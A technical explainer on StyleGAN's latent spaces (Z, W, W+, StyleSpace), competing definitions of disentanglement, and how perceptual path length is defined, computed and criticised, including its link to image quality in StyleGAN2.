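# Interpreting GAN Latent Spaces with Perceptual Path Length, Linear Separability and Attribute Vectors

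## Latent codes, StyleGAN's latent spaces and the meaning of entanglement

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained in competition. One, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into an image. The other, the discriminator, estimates whether an image is real or generated. The list is called a latent code, and the space of all codes is the latent space. After training on photographs of faces, a generator produces a new face for almost any code, and nearby codes usually give similar faces. Training doesn't specify which codes should give old or smiling faces, so researchers have to find out afterwards how these features are arranged in the latent space. They have mainly measured how smoothly the image changes between two codes (perceptual path length), tested how well a flat boundary divides codes with an attribute from codes without it (linear separability),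 and looked for a vector that changes one attribute when added to a code (an attribute vector).

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced GANs. Most of the work on latent spaces concerns a later model, StyleGAN, which NVIDIA researchers published in 2018 and revised as StyleGAN2 in 2019.

GANs no longer lead image generation. In their survey *Visual Generation in the New Era*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) say the field is now led by diffusion models, which remove noise from an image step by step, and by flow, autoregressive and hybrid models. GANs are still used where one-step speed or fine control through the latent code matters more than following a text prompt. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) also notes that GANs have often scaled less well than their rivals. Neglect may explain part of the gap. *The GAN is dead;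 long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) describes a GAN with a better-behaved loss and modern network components that compares favourably with StyleGAN and several diffusion models on standard image sets. Adversarial training is also used in other systems. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) used a single adversarial loss to compress a text-to-image diffusion model into a one-step generator that outscored the multi-step original. Older GANs remain attractive for interpreting latent spaces, though. In *LatentGandr*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe directions in diffusion models' latent spaces as less closely tied to meaning than those in GANs, even though diffusion models produce better images.

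### What training demands of the generator

The generator $G$ starts from a code $z$, typically a few hundred independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 (a Gaussian code). The discriminator $D$ takes an image $x$ and outputs the probability that $x$ came from the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues defined one quantity for both networks:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

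Training alternates between updating $D$ on a batch of real and generated images to raise the quantity and updating $G$ on a batch of codes to lower it. Early on, the generated images are so poor that $D$ classifies them as fake with near certainty, and the second term gives $G$ almost no gradient. In practice, therefore, $G$ maximises $\log D(G(z))$ instead.

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

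$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the density of real images and $p_g$ the density of generated ones. Substituting it back shows that the generator reaches its minimum, $-\log 4$, only when $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$. This asks for more than realism. If 5% of the training faces wear glasses, a perfect generator has to turn 5% of its random codes into faces with glasses. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Real GANs only approximate the result, and sometimes fail badly, as when $G$ turns many different codes into the same image.

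The usual measure of the remaining gap is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It compares the mean and covariance of the features that InceptionV3, a network that classifies photographs, extracts from real and generated images. A lower FID is better. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, caution that such classifiers respond more to texture than to shape, so two generators with the same FID can differ visibly in quality.

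A few datasets recur in this work. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels for each image, such as smiling or eyeglasses, and CelebA-HQ is a high-resolution version with the same labels. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced both StyleGAN and FFHQ, a dataset of 70,000 faces from Flickr at 1024 × 1024 pixels, with much more variety in age, ethnicity and background than CelebA-HQ. LSUN contains images of other subjects, including bedrooms, cars and cats. On FFHQ, StyleGAN reached an FID of 4.40, compared with 5.25 for a tuned generator of the traditional design.

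Gaussian codes have one geometric property that matters whenever someone moves between them. In many dimensions nearly all of them have about the same length, roughly the square root of the number of dimensions. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, gives the example of 100 dimensions, where random codes have a length very close to 10. Linear interpolation, $(1-t)z_1 + t z_2$, follows the straight line between two codes, and since two random codes lie nearly at right angles, the length drops to about 7 at the midpoint. That is more than four standard deviations below the expected length, so the generator will almost never have met such a code in training. White recommended spherical interpolation (slerp) instead, which follows an arc. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two codes, the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the arc is

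$$\frac{1}{\sin\theta}\Big[\, z_2 \sin(t\theta) + z_1 \sin(\theta - t\theta) \,\Big].$$

With StyleGAN's 512 dimensions the problem is worse: the typical length is about 22.6 and the straight-line midpoint falls to about 16.

### One code through StyleGAN

A traditional generator receives the latent code only at its first layer. StyleGAN instead starts by passing its input code $z$, a list of 512 numbers that is a point in the space Z, through a mapping network $f$ of eight fully connected layers. The output, $w = f(z)$, is another list of 512 numbers, a point in the intermediate space W.

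A separate synthesis network paints the picture. It begins from a 4 × 4 array of learned values, the same for every image, and builds up to 1024 × 1024 through 18 layers, two at each resolution. Each layer holds a stack of feature maps, or channels: grids of numbers that record how strongly some pattern is present at each place in the image. The code enters only by rescaling these channels. At each layer a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) turns $w$ into style parameters, and the original StyleGAN applied them to each channel $x_i$ as

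$$\text{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}.$$

The fraction removes the channel's mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, and the style then supplies a new scale $y_{s,i}$ and offset $y_{b,i}$. Because the next layer normalises again, each style controls only one convolution before another style replaces it. Random noise added at every layer controls details such as the placement of individual hairs.

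StyleGAN2 simplified the operation by dropping the offset, which leaves one style parameter per channel. It multiplies the convolution weights directly, $v'_{ijk} = s_i v_{ijk}$, where $s_i$ is the style parameter for input channel $i$, and then rescales the weights so that the outputs keep roughly unit standard deviation.

Ordinarily every layer receives the same $w$. Nothing in the machinery requires this, however, and feeding a different W code to each layer gives a larger space, W+. The style parameters themselves form yet another space, S, which Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, named StyleSpace. Their counts for a 1024 × 1024 StyleGAN2 are these:

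| Space | What one code is | Numbers in a code |
|---|---|---|
| Z | the random input | 512 |
| W | the mapping network's output | 512 |
| W+ | a separate W code for each of 18 layers | 9,216 |
| S | one scale per channel | 9,088 |

Of the numbers in S, 6,048 scale feature maps and 3,040 belong to the blocks that convert feature maps into colours. An ordinary image gets all its styles from one $w$ through affine maps, so the styles of ordinary images lie in an affine subspace of S with at most 512 dimensions. Changing a single channel, or giving one layer a different $w$, generally moves the styles out of that subspace.

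How well the generator handles different codes at different layers depends partly on its training. Karras, Laine and Aila mixed codes by using one $w$ for the early layers and another for the rest. Copying the styles at the coarsest resolutions (4 × 4 and 8 × 8) from one face to another carried over pose, face shape and eyeglasses, while copying those from 64 × 64 upwards carried over mainly the colour scheme and fine texture. Mixing two codes at test time worsened the FID from 4.42 to 8.22 for a network trained without mixing, but only from 4.40 to 5.11 for one trained with mixed codes in 90% of its training images.

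Much of the popularity of W+ comes from its use in inversion, the search for a code whose image matches a given photograph. In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) started from the average W code and used gradient descent to reduce the difference between the generated image and the photograph, both pixel by pixel and in the features of an image classifier. This gave good results in W+ but no reasonable ones in W. In W+, they could even reproduce cats, paintings and cars with a generator trained only on faces, but the codes lay far from the average, about 83 units away for a car compared with 31 for a face. Interpolating between two of these non-face codes produced degraded images, and when the codes were for different kinds of object, the contours of human faces appeared. A W+ code that reproduces a photograph may therefore lie in a region that has little to do with how the generator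 normally makes images.

### Three uses of the word "disentangled"

Features are entangled if changing one through the latent code also changes others, and disentangled otherwise. However, Almudévar and Ortega (2024) note in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* that the field has no widely agreed definition of disentanglement, and *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023) treats it as an open question whether one definition implies another. For StyleGAN, it helps to distinguish whether features change along straight lines in the latent space, whether each can be controlled independently, and whether each matches a single coordinate.

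Straight change means that a feature varies along the same direction everywhere in the space. If age is straight in W, then age rises with $n \cdot w + b$ for some unit vector $n$ and constant $b$. The codes where this expression equals a given value form a hyperplane, a flat boundary with one dimension fewer than the space, and $n$ is its normal vector, the direction that crosses it at a right angle. Researchers usually find such a boundary with a linear support vector machine, an algorithm that separates codes with yes-or-no labels by the widest margin, with a penalty for codes on the wrong side. The labels come from an attribute classifier, a network that scores images for one attribute. Karras, Laine and Aila trained 40 of these on CelebA-HQ, one for each CelebA attribute, and ran them on generated images. Because the classifiers were trained on celebrity photographs, their labels for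 generated FFHQ-style faces contain some error, which carries over to any result that depends on them.

Independent control of a feature means that the code can move along some path, straight or curved, that changes that feature and leaves the others unchanged. For example, if age is the angle around the centre of a two-dimensional space and smiling is the distance from the centre, either can change without the other, but changing only age means moving the code along a circle. Conversely, two features can each vary along a straight line and still not be independently controllable, if the same direction changes both.

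Coordinate matching is the strictest requirement, because each feature must correspond to a single number in the code. A space where age is $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and smiling is $(w_1 - w_2)/\sqrt{2}$ doesn't meet it, since changing $w_1$ or $w_2$ alone alters both features. Each feature can still change without the other, because both are linear and their directions are orthogonal.

Authors define disentanglement differently. Karras, Laine and Aila describe the goal as a latent space made of linear subspaces that each control one factor. This requires linear change and independent control, but doesn't require factors to align with the coordinate axes. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman call a representation perfectly disentangled when each dimension controls one attribute and each attribute is controlled by one dimension, and they use that standard to compare W with the individual channels of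 S. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) use "abstract" only for representations that encode variables linearly and approximately orthogonally, and "disentangled" for those that encode them orthogonally, whether or not the encoding is linear. One author may therefore call W disentangled and another call it entangled because their definitions differ, even if both describe W correctly.

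Disentanglement is also confused with statistical independence. Two features can be related in the data even if each can be changed separately. In Almudévar and Ortega's example, one part of a code records a banana's shape and another records its colour. However cleanly the two parts are separated, you can still infer from the shape part that the colour is probably yellow. Older definitions mostly assume that features vary independently, which they seldom do in real photographs.

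### Why Z must be entangled, and why W need not be

Karras, Laine and Aila based their argument for the mapping network on this dependence. In their example, the features are masculinity and hair length, and the training set has no long-haired men. Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent coordinates of $z$, and a face is masculine when $z_1 > 0$ and has long hair when $z_2 > 0$. Each condition holds for half of all codes, so both hold for a quarter. A quarter of the generated images would then show long-haired men, the discriminator would learn to reject them, and training would change the generator until those codes produced something else. Moving the thresholds would not eliminate the long-haired men. If the three remaining combinations are equally common, masculine faces and long hair each occur a third of the time, so with independent coordinates a ninth of the samples would still show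 long-haired men.

The distribution of $z$ is fixed in advance, so only the map from codes to features can give way. Karras and colleagues concluded that it has to become curved, squeezing the missing combination out of Z. Strictly, with two features there is another way out. A Gaussian has some density everywhere, so two half-spaces never overlap in Z only if their normal vectors point in exactly opposite directions. The generator could therefore keep flat boundaries by placing both features on one line, with men at one end, long-haired women at the other and short-haired women in between. Masculinity and hair length would be straight but no longer open to independent control. With three features that exclude one another, such as black, blond and grey hair, even this fails, because three vectors cannot all be opposite to each other. Some boundary must then bend. (StyleGAN rescales each $z$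 to a common length, which in 512 dimensions hardly alters the result for any feature that is not extremely rare.)

Rare combinations of features are a milder problem than absent ones. In White's counts for CelebA, 48% of faces smile and 48% have an open mouth. If the two features were independent, 23% of the images would show both, but 36% do. Flat boundaries can reproduce this overlap if, treating both features as evenly split, their normal vectors are about 43 degrees apart. Uneven data thus prevent Z from having independent features at right angles, but only something closer to outright exclusion of a combination forces the boundaries to curve.

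In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved a related result for coordinate matching. They assume that the code's coordinates are independent with a fixed distribution, that the true features are correlated, and that a smooth, reversible map connects features and codes. A model can then match the data perfectly only if it is entangled. If each coordinate depended on just one feature, the features would have to be independent too, but they are correlated. In their example, a model with separate coordinates for foot length and body height would produce tall people with tiny feet too often. The theorem does not show that the map must curve, since a tilt is enough to violate coordinate matching.

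W can avoid this entanglement because its distribution is not fixed in advance. The mapping network determines where codes fall in W and can leave a region empty. Masculinity and hair length could then run along straight perpendicular axes, with no codes in the quadrant where long-haired men would be. Even the three hair colours can have flat boundaries if there are no codes where those boundaries overlap. The drawback is that an edit can push a code into the empty region, where training has not directly constrained the generator's output.

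Some premises of this argument are more secure than others. The input distribution is fixed by design. The close match between generated and real densities is a theorem about ideal GANs, and an FID of 4.40 does not rule out a few images of a missing combination, such as long-haired men. Karras and colleagues drew the gaps in the data as an illustration and did not count missing combinations in FFHQ. White's figures show that CelebA is uneven, which is a weaker claim. Karras and colleagues did note that artificial datasets for disentanglement research contain every combination equally often, so the problem does not arise there.

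The weakest step in the argument is the inference that training will straighten W because it can. Karras and colleagues only hypothesized a pressure in that direction, because realistic images should be easier to generate from a disentangled code. They devised perceptual path length and the linear separability score to check whether W was in fact straighter than Z.

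## Perceptual path length: definition and first measurements

Perceptual path length (PPL) grew out of an odd finding about interpolation. Laine (2018), in *Feature-Based Metrics for Exploring the Latent Space of Generative Models*, moved in a straight line from one face's latent code to another's, using a GAN trained on CelebA-HQ. Such paths were prone to "hallucinating features that are not present at either endpoint", where one might expect each feature to change gradually from its first value to its last. For example, glasses might appear halfway between two faces without glasses and then vanish.

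Laine looked for better paths by comparing images using the features that VGG-19, a network trained to classify photographs, extracts from them. Earlier researchers had searched for the path along which the pixels change least, but this favours images that look like double exposures, because the smallest pixel change between two photographs is a cross-fade. Laine used an optimiser to move the intermediate points of a 32-segment path until the VGG-19 features changed as little as possible. The new paths looked more natural and mostly avoided the extra features, although Laine showed only a few examples and didn't count how often these appeared. The optimiser could also reduce the total change in VGG-19 features by passing through darker images, whose features differ less, so Laine had to equalise brightness and contrast to prevent this.

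Karras, Laine and colleagues built on this observation by measuring how drastically the image changes along the path, without altering the path itself. They treated features that appear midway as a sign of entanglement and expected a less curved latent space to give smoother transitions.

### LPIPS, the distance between two images

Measuring visible change requires a distance that roughly matches what people see. Pixel differences do this badly, because blurring a photograph changes its appearance a lot but its pixel values relatively little. PPL uses LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which is built from the features of image classifiers. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced it.

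To compare images $x$ and $x_0$, one passes both through a classifier, here VGG16, a close relative of VGG-19. At each of five layers and each location in the image, the network produces a list of channel activations. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, subtracts one image's list from the other's, multiplies each channel's difference by a fitted weight, and adds up the squares. It averages the result over locations and sums over layers:

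$$d(x, x_0) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\| a_l \odot \left(\hat{y}^l_{hw} - \hat{y}^l_{0,hw}\right) \right\|^2$$

Here $\hat{y}^l_{hw}$ is the scaled list at layer $l$ and location $(h,w)$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width, and $a_l$ contains the layer's weights. With VGG16 there are 1,472 of these weights across the layers used, one per channel.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human choices. People saw a patch of 64 × 64 pixels and two distorted versions of it, and picked the version closer to the original. The dataset has about 484,000 of these choices. On the test patches, people were 73.9% consistent with one another. Before any fitting, VGG features matched people's choices 67.0% of the time, compared with 63.2% for plain pixel distance and 50% for guessing. Fitting the weights added about 1.5 points to VGG's score on the outputs of real image-processing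 algorithms.

LPIPS is therefore a better guide than pixel distance, but it falls some way short of reproducing human judgement. It also captures only a particular kind of similarity. Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly to focus on low-level qualities and avoid disagreements about meaning, and they did not fit the weights to judgements about whether two faces look the same age.

### The formulas and their settings

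For the input space Z, Karras and colleagues defined

$$l_Z = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\, d\big(G(\text{slerp}(z_1, z_2; t)),\; G(\text{slerp}(z_1, z_2; t+\varepsilon))\big)\right]$$

and for the intermediate space W

$$l_W = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\, d\big(g(\text{lerp}(f(z_1), f(z_2); t)),\; g(\text{lerp}(f(z_1), f(z_2); t+\varepsilon))\big)\right].$$

In these formulas, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are random codes, $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $f$ is the mapping network, $g$ is the synthesis network, and $G$ is the whole generator. The step $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001. Codes in Z all have the same length after rescaling, so the path between them is an arc (slerp), which preserves that length. Codes in W vary in length, and the path between them is a straight line (lerp).

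Each PPL sample starts with two randomly drawn latent codes and a random point on the path between them. The generator produces one image at that point and another a step $\varepsilon$ further on, where $\varepsilon$ is a ten-thousandth of the path. The sample's value is the LPIPS distance between the two images divided by $\varepsilon^2$, and PPL is the average over 100,000 samples. The procedure never follows a whole path. A PPL of 200 corresponds to an average LPIPS distance of 0.000002, so the two images in a sample look identical.

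PPL divides by $\varepsilon^2$ because LPIPS sums squared differences. Halving a small step quarters the distance, and dividing by the squared step cancels this, so the score hardly depends on the step size. Without the division, the distances summed along a path would shrink toward zero as the path was divided more finely, although Karras and colleagues explain PPL as this sum. On a path that scores 200, the distances add up to 0.02 over 10,000 equal segments and 0.002 over 100,000. Fragemann, Ardizzone and colleagues (2022) print the formula without the division in *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications*, so their version also goes to zero with the step.

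Several further settings appear only in the program. NVIDIA's *Perceptual Path Length* (2021), which the company describes as matching the original implementation, shows them exactly:

- The program crops each face image before comparing. From 1024 × 1024 pixels it keeps a 512 × 512 window, centred horizontally and slightly low, so that the score reflects the face more than the background. It then averages blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, which leaves LPIPS a picture of 128 × 128.
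- Both images in a sample receive the same random noise. With different noise, individual hairs would differ between the two images however small the step, and dividing that difference by $\varepsilon^2$ would swamp everything else.
- Before averaging, the program discards samples below the 1st percentile and above the 99th.

Programs that compute PPL can use different settings. The one in Lightning AI's *Perceptual Path Length (PPL)*, for example, resizes images to 64 pixels by default. PPL has no fixed threshold for a good score, so two scores are comparable only if they come from the same program, settings and type of image.

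Karras and colleagues also reported a second version, which samples only the ends of paths instead of the full range of $t$. NVIDIA's program does this by setting $t = 0$ and measuring the first small step from one random code towards another.

### Why PPL is a squared speed and not a length

For a small step, calculus gives the formula a simpler form. Call the path $\gamma(t)$ and its velocity $v = \gamma'(t)$. In W the velocity is just $w_2 - w_1$, the same all along the line. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix that says how each pixel changes for a small change in each coordinate of the code, so a step of $\varepsilon$ changes the image by

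$$\delta \approx \varepsilon J v.$$

LPIPS is zero for identical images and never negative, so for two nearly identical images the distance has no first-order part and begins with a quadratic one:

$$d(x, x + \delta) \approx \delta^\top M \delta.$$

The matrix $M$ depends on the image $x$ and says how much LPIPS counts each small pixel change. Substituting the first expression into the second gives $\varepsilon^2\, v^\top J^\top M J v$, and after the division by $\varepsilon^2$,

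$$\text{PPL} \approx \mathbb{E}\left[v^\top J^\top M J v\right].$$

The quantity in brackets is $s(t)^2$, where $s(t)$ is the speed at which the image changes as the code travels the whole path in one unit of time. This speed is measured in the units of LPIPS's underlying features. PPL is the average of $s^2$, whereas the length of the path would be the average of $s$.

Paths of the same perceptual length can have very different scores. Suppose the length is 10. If the image changes at constant speed, $s$ is 10 throughout and the score is $10^2 = 100$. If all the change occurs in one tenth of the path, $s$ is 100 there and zero elsewhere, so the score is $0.1 \times 100^2 = 1{,}000$.

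For a single path, the average of $s^2$ equals the squared length plus the variance of the speed, so a high score can come from a long path or an uneven one. A steady path of length 20 scores 400, and so does a path of length 10 with all its change spread evenly over a quarter of the interpolation. Features of the kind Laine noticed raise the score because the image has to gain the glasses and then lose them. But we can't tell from the score alone whether the image took such a detour or changed directly but abruptly.

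Laine had already distinguished path length from its squared version, calling the latter path energy, and preferred energy because minimising it penalises large jumps. An optimiser that minimises the length of a path made of separate points can bunch all the points at the two ends and leave one big jump between them. StyleGAN's measure is also an energy, although Karras and colleagues called it a length.

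Speed is measured relative to the whole path, regardless of how far apart the two codes are. If training doubled every coordinate in W and halved the synthesis network's response to them, $v$ would double, $J$ would halve, and the score would stay the same. The same holds for any invertible linear transformation of W that the synthesis network compensates for. This makes comparisons between Z and W more meaningful than they first appear. For a given generator, the paths in Z and W begin and end with the same two images, so only the route between them differs.

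Discarding extreme samples can hide abrupt changes. Suppose that every path has a length of 10 and all the change falls within one two-hundredth of the way. The mean squared speed is then 20,000, but only 0.5% of the samples would land where anything changes. The program would discard those as part of the top 1%, and the score would be zero. Real generators are surely less abrupt than that. Still, the trimming keeps a few extreme values from dominating the average by removing the kind of sample that a measure of drastic change is supposed to catch.

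### StyleGAN's scores

Karras and colleagues measured generators trained on FFHQ. In the table, "traditional" refers to their tuned version of the older design, and "mixing" means that some images were generated during training from two latent codes, applied at different layers.

| Generator | Space | PPL, full paths | PPL, ends only | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, no mapping network | Z | 412.0 | 415.3 | 5.25 |
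| Traditional, 8-layer mapping network | Z | 896.2 | 902.0 | 4.87 |
| Same generator | W | 324.5 | 212.2 | 4.87 |
| Style-based, before noise inputs | W | 446.2 | 376.6 | 4.88 |
| Style-based, with noise inputs | W | 200.5 | 160.6 | 4.42 |
| The same plus 50% mixing | W | 231.5 | 182.1 | 4.41 |
| The same plus 90% mixing (final StyleGAN) | W | 234.0 | 195.9 | 4.40 |
| Style-based, no mapping network | Z | 283.5 | 285.5 | 5.06 |
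| Style-based, 1-layer mapping network | W | 219.9 | 209.4 | 4.60 |
| Style-based, 2-layer mapping network | W | 217.8 | 199.9 | 4.43 |

The main result is a drop in perceptual path length from 412.0 for the traditional generator in Z to 200.5 for the style-based generator in W. Karras and colleagues concluded that W is perceptually more linear than Z. But several things changed between the two measurements, and the rest of the table shows that the mapping network does not account for the whole drop.

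The cleanest test of W against Z is the traditional generator with a mapping network added, because both scores come from the same network. It scores 896.2 in Z and 324.5 in W, so paths through W have well under half the mean squared speed of paths through Z. This is good evidence that a mapping network can undo much of the bending in Z. Most of the gap, though, comes from Z getting worse. Without a mapping network, the generator scored 412.0 in Z. Adding one brought the score down only to 324.5, measured in W, while the score in Z more than doubled. Karras and colleagues took the rise to show that a GAN's input space can be arbitrarily entangled. Once the generator works from W, training does not reward short paths in Z.

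For the style-based generator, the biggest improvement came from adding noise inputs, which cut PPL from 446.2 to 200.5. Before that step, PPL on full paths was slightly worse in W than in the traditional generator's Z. PPL probably fell because noise now determines details that the latent code used to control. Karras and colleagues point out that a generator without noise inputs has to produce random-looking detail, such as the placement of hairs, from the code itself. A small change in the code then shuffles the hairs, and LPIPS, which is tuned on low-level similarity, measures this as a difference. With noise inputs, the hairs depend largely on the noise, which PPL holds fixed within each sample. If this explains the drop, much of it is weak evidence that age and smiling are better separated, and StyleGAN's linear separability score barely changed at this step.

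Having a mapping network mattered more than its depth. A style-based generator with no mapping network scored 283.5 in Z, far below the traditional generator's 412.0. One layer brought the score to 219.9 in W and two layers to 217.8, but the final version with eight layers scored 234.0. Only the path-end scores kept improving with depth, from 209.4 to 199.9 to 195.9. Training with mixed codes made PPL somewhat worse. Karras and colleagues suggested that mixing makes it harder for W to encode features that span several scales of the image.

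#### Full paths or ends only

Some of these comparisons depend on whether they use full paths or only the endpoints. Without noise inputs, the style-based generator scores worse than the traditional one on full paths (446.2 against 412.0) but better at the endpoints (376.6 against 415.3).

Karras and colleagues argued that full paths are biased against W. A straight line between two ordinary codes in W may cross a region that the mapping network leaves empty, such as the one for long-haired men, where images may be poor and change erratically. Z has no such regions, so they predicted that sampling only the ends of paths would lower the score in W but not change it in Z. As predicted, the W score fell by about a third for the traditional generator and by a sixth for the final StyleGAN, while every Z score stayed within 1% of its full-path value.

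The part of the prediction about Z was almost certain to hold. Random codes in Z are equally likely to point in any direction, and at every point along an arc between two of them, the code and the direction of the path are as typical as at the start. The two versions of PPL must therefore agree on average in Z, whatever the generator does, and the small differences in the table can only come from sampling or rounding error.

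The drop in W is a real finding, but untrained regions are not the only possible cause. The middle of a straight line between two random codes tends to lie closer to the average code than either end does. If a flat boundary near the average code separates faces with an attribute from faces without it, points in the middle of paths will lie nearer to that boundary than ordinary codes do, and the image will change faster there. This would happen even if the generator handled every code on the path well. Karras and colleagues did not test the two explanations against each other.

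Measuring only the ends of a path also leaves out the middle, which was the subject of the complaint by Laine that led to PPL. A measurement at the ends shows how sensitive the generator is around the codes it normally receives, which is useful, but it misses a pair of glasses that appears and disappears at the midpoint.

#### PPL during training

The course of training gives little support to the hypothesis that training presses W towards a disentangled arrangement. Karras and colleagues followed FID and PPL over 25 million training images for both the traditional generator and the final StyleGAN. After both had reached full resolution, at 8.4 million images, FID kept falling slowly and PPL slowly rose. They read this as better images at the cost of a more entangled representation, and left open whether the trade-off was avoidable. (NVIDIA's next version, StyleGAN2, added a training penalty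 based on the same idea as PPL.)

PPL may also have risen because the generator learned to draw finer detail and a wider range of faces. The image then changes more along the same path between two faces, so PPL would increase even if the arrangement of features in W stayed the same. But under either explanation, the rise is not evidence that W gets straighter as training continues.

### Low scores without disentanglement

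Much of the later literature presents PPL as a measure of entanglement. Borji (2021) writes in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* that it measures whether and how much a generator's latent space is entangled. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) raised two objections to that reading in *Disentangling GAN with One-Hot Sampling and Orthogonal Regularization*, where they also proposed a rival measure and their own GAN, OOGAN.

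A path along which nothing changes gets the best possible PPL score. For example, if a generator ignores its code and always draws the same face, its Jacobian is zero everywhere, so $v^\top J^\top M J v$ and PPL are both zero, even though its latent space contains no features. The formula fully supports Liu and colleagues on this point.

The discriminator would reject such a generator, and the problem would show up at once in its FID. Partial versions of the problem are harder to spot. StyleGAN users often improve average image quality by pulling codes towards the mean of W, $w' = \bar{w} + \psi(w - \bar{w})$ with $\psi$ below 1, which makes the faces more alike. The velocity along a path between two such codes is multiplied by $\psi$, so PPL is multiplied by roughly $\psi^2$ if the generator is about equally sensitive nearer the mean. At $\psi = 0.7$ the score would fall by about half, although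 the generator and its latent space are unchanged. A lower PPL is therefore an improvement only if the images are still as varied. FID is an imperfect check on variety because it also depends on image quality.

Other measures based on derivatives share this weakness. In *The Hessian Penalty*, Peebles et al. (2020) trained GANs with a penalty on second derivatives, meant to stop one coordinate from altering another's effect, and noted that a generator could satisfy it by ignoring its latent code. They saw a mild form of this on synthetic images with four varying features, where six of the generator's twelve coordinates ended up with almost no effect on the image. This was welcome in that case because the generator had more coordinates than it needed.

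Liu and colleagues also object that PPL reflects how evenly the image changes, not what changes in it. Suppose that moving along some direction in W makes a face older and adds a smile, both at a steady rate. The path scores well because it has no jumps or detours, but anyone who wanted to change only the age would get the smile too. PPL therefore gives some indication of whether features change along straight lines, but very little of whether each can change without the others.

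A high PPL does not necessarily mean that features are entangled, either. According to *A survey on GANs for computer vision* (2022), a drastic change in the image for a tiny change in the code means that several features are changing together, but one feature can cause such a change alone. If glasses appear within a short stretch of the path and nothing else changes, the score is high without any entanglement. PPL also gives more weight to features that change more of the image. A turn of the head moves nearly every edge in the face and a slight smile moves only a few, so a generator can lower its PPL considerably by making pose change more smoothly, even if expressions change as abruptly as before.

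These weights come from VGG16 as well as from the generator. *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units* (2021) says the score is hard to trust when the generated images are unlike those the outside network suits. It also notes that PPL captures only first derivatives, or speed. Bending involves second derivatives and affects PPL only through the extra distance or unevenness it causes. Peebles and colleagues used PPL because most other scores need an encoder, a network that turns images back into codes. They call PPL a measure of smoothness, while Fragemann and colleagues list it under "latent space structure" and other scores under disentanglement. Both descriptions of PPL fit the formula better than "entanglement" does.

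## Path length, smoothness and image quality

While revising StyleGAN in 2019, NVIDIA's researchers noticed that generators with low PPL tended to produce better images, even where FID showed no difference. In the StyleGAN2 paper, Karras and colleagues therefore used PPL as an indicator of image quality and added a training penalty that made the generator smoother.

### Equal FID, different PPL

*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* compares two pairs of generators, one trained on LSUN's cat images and the other on its car images. Each pair has the original StyleGAN and a snapshot of StyleGAN2 from early in training with the same FID. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble the training data, and recall is the share of the training data that the generator can produce.

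| Images | Generator | FID | Precision | Recall | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | StyleGAN | 8.53 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 924 |
| Cats | StyleGAN2, early snapshot | 8.53 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 387 |
| Cars | StyleGAN | 3.27 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 1485 |
| Cars | StyleGAN2, early snapshot | 3.27 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 437 |

Karras and colleagues printed unselected samples from all four generators. The generators with low PPL more often produced objects shaped like cats or cars. The researchers thought the other scores didn't reflect this difference because they rely on classifiers biased towards texture, so a blob with convincing fur can pass for a cat. PPL also uses a classifier, but only to measure how fast images change, which doesn't require recognising a well-formed cat.

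Two pairs judged by eye are weak evidence, and the generators in each pair also differ in architecture. Comparing images from a single generator removes the architectural difference. Karras and colleagues scored individual images by sampling small steps around each image's code in W, so that a generator's PPL is the average of its images' scores. For StyleGAN's cats, the scores had a long upper tail. Images from the lowest-scoring tenth looked coherent, and those from the highest-scoring tenth often did not. This evidence is more convincing, but it still consists of example images, without human ratings or a correlation coefficient. A cluttered image may also score higher than a plain one because it contains more that can change.

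### Why bad images might change quickly

Karras and colleagues hypothesised that, because the discriminator penalises broken images, the most direct way for training to improve average image quality is to stretch the regions of latent space that give good images. This would squeeze the broken images into a smaller region without removing them. A path that crosses this region passes from a good image to a broken one and back within a short distance, so the image changes fast and PPL is high. They also supposed that these distortions accumulate and eventually make training less effective.

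*Learning disconnected manifolds* (2020) gives independent support for the link between steep regions and bad images. Its argument is that a generator is continuous, so if the real images fall into separate groups, such as handwritten 0s and 6s, some codes must produce images that belong to neither group. Making the generator steeper between the groups leaves fewer such codes. For example, suppose a flat boundary divides Gaussian codes into two equal groups and the crossing between them is 0.1 wide. About 4% of codes then fall in the crossing, and a generator twice as steep there would halve that to 2%.

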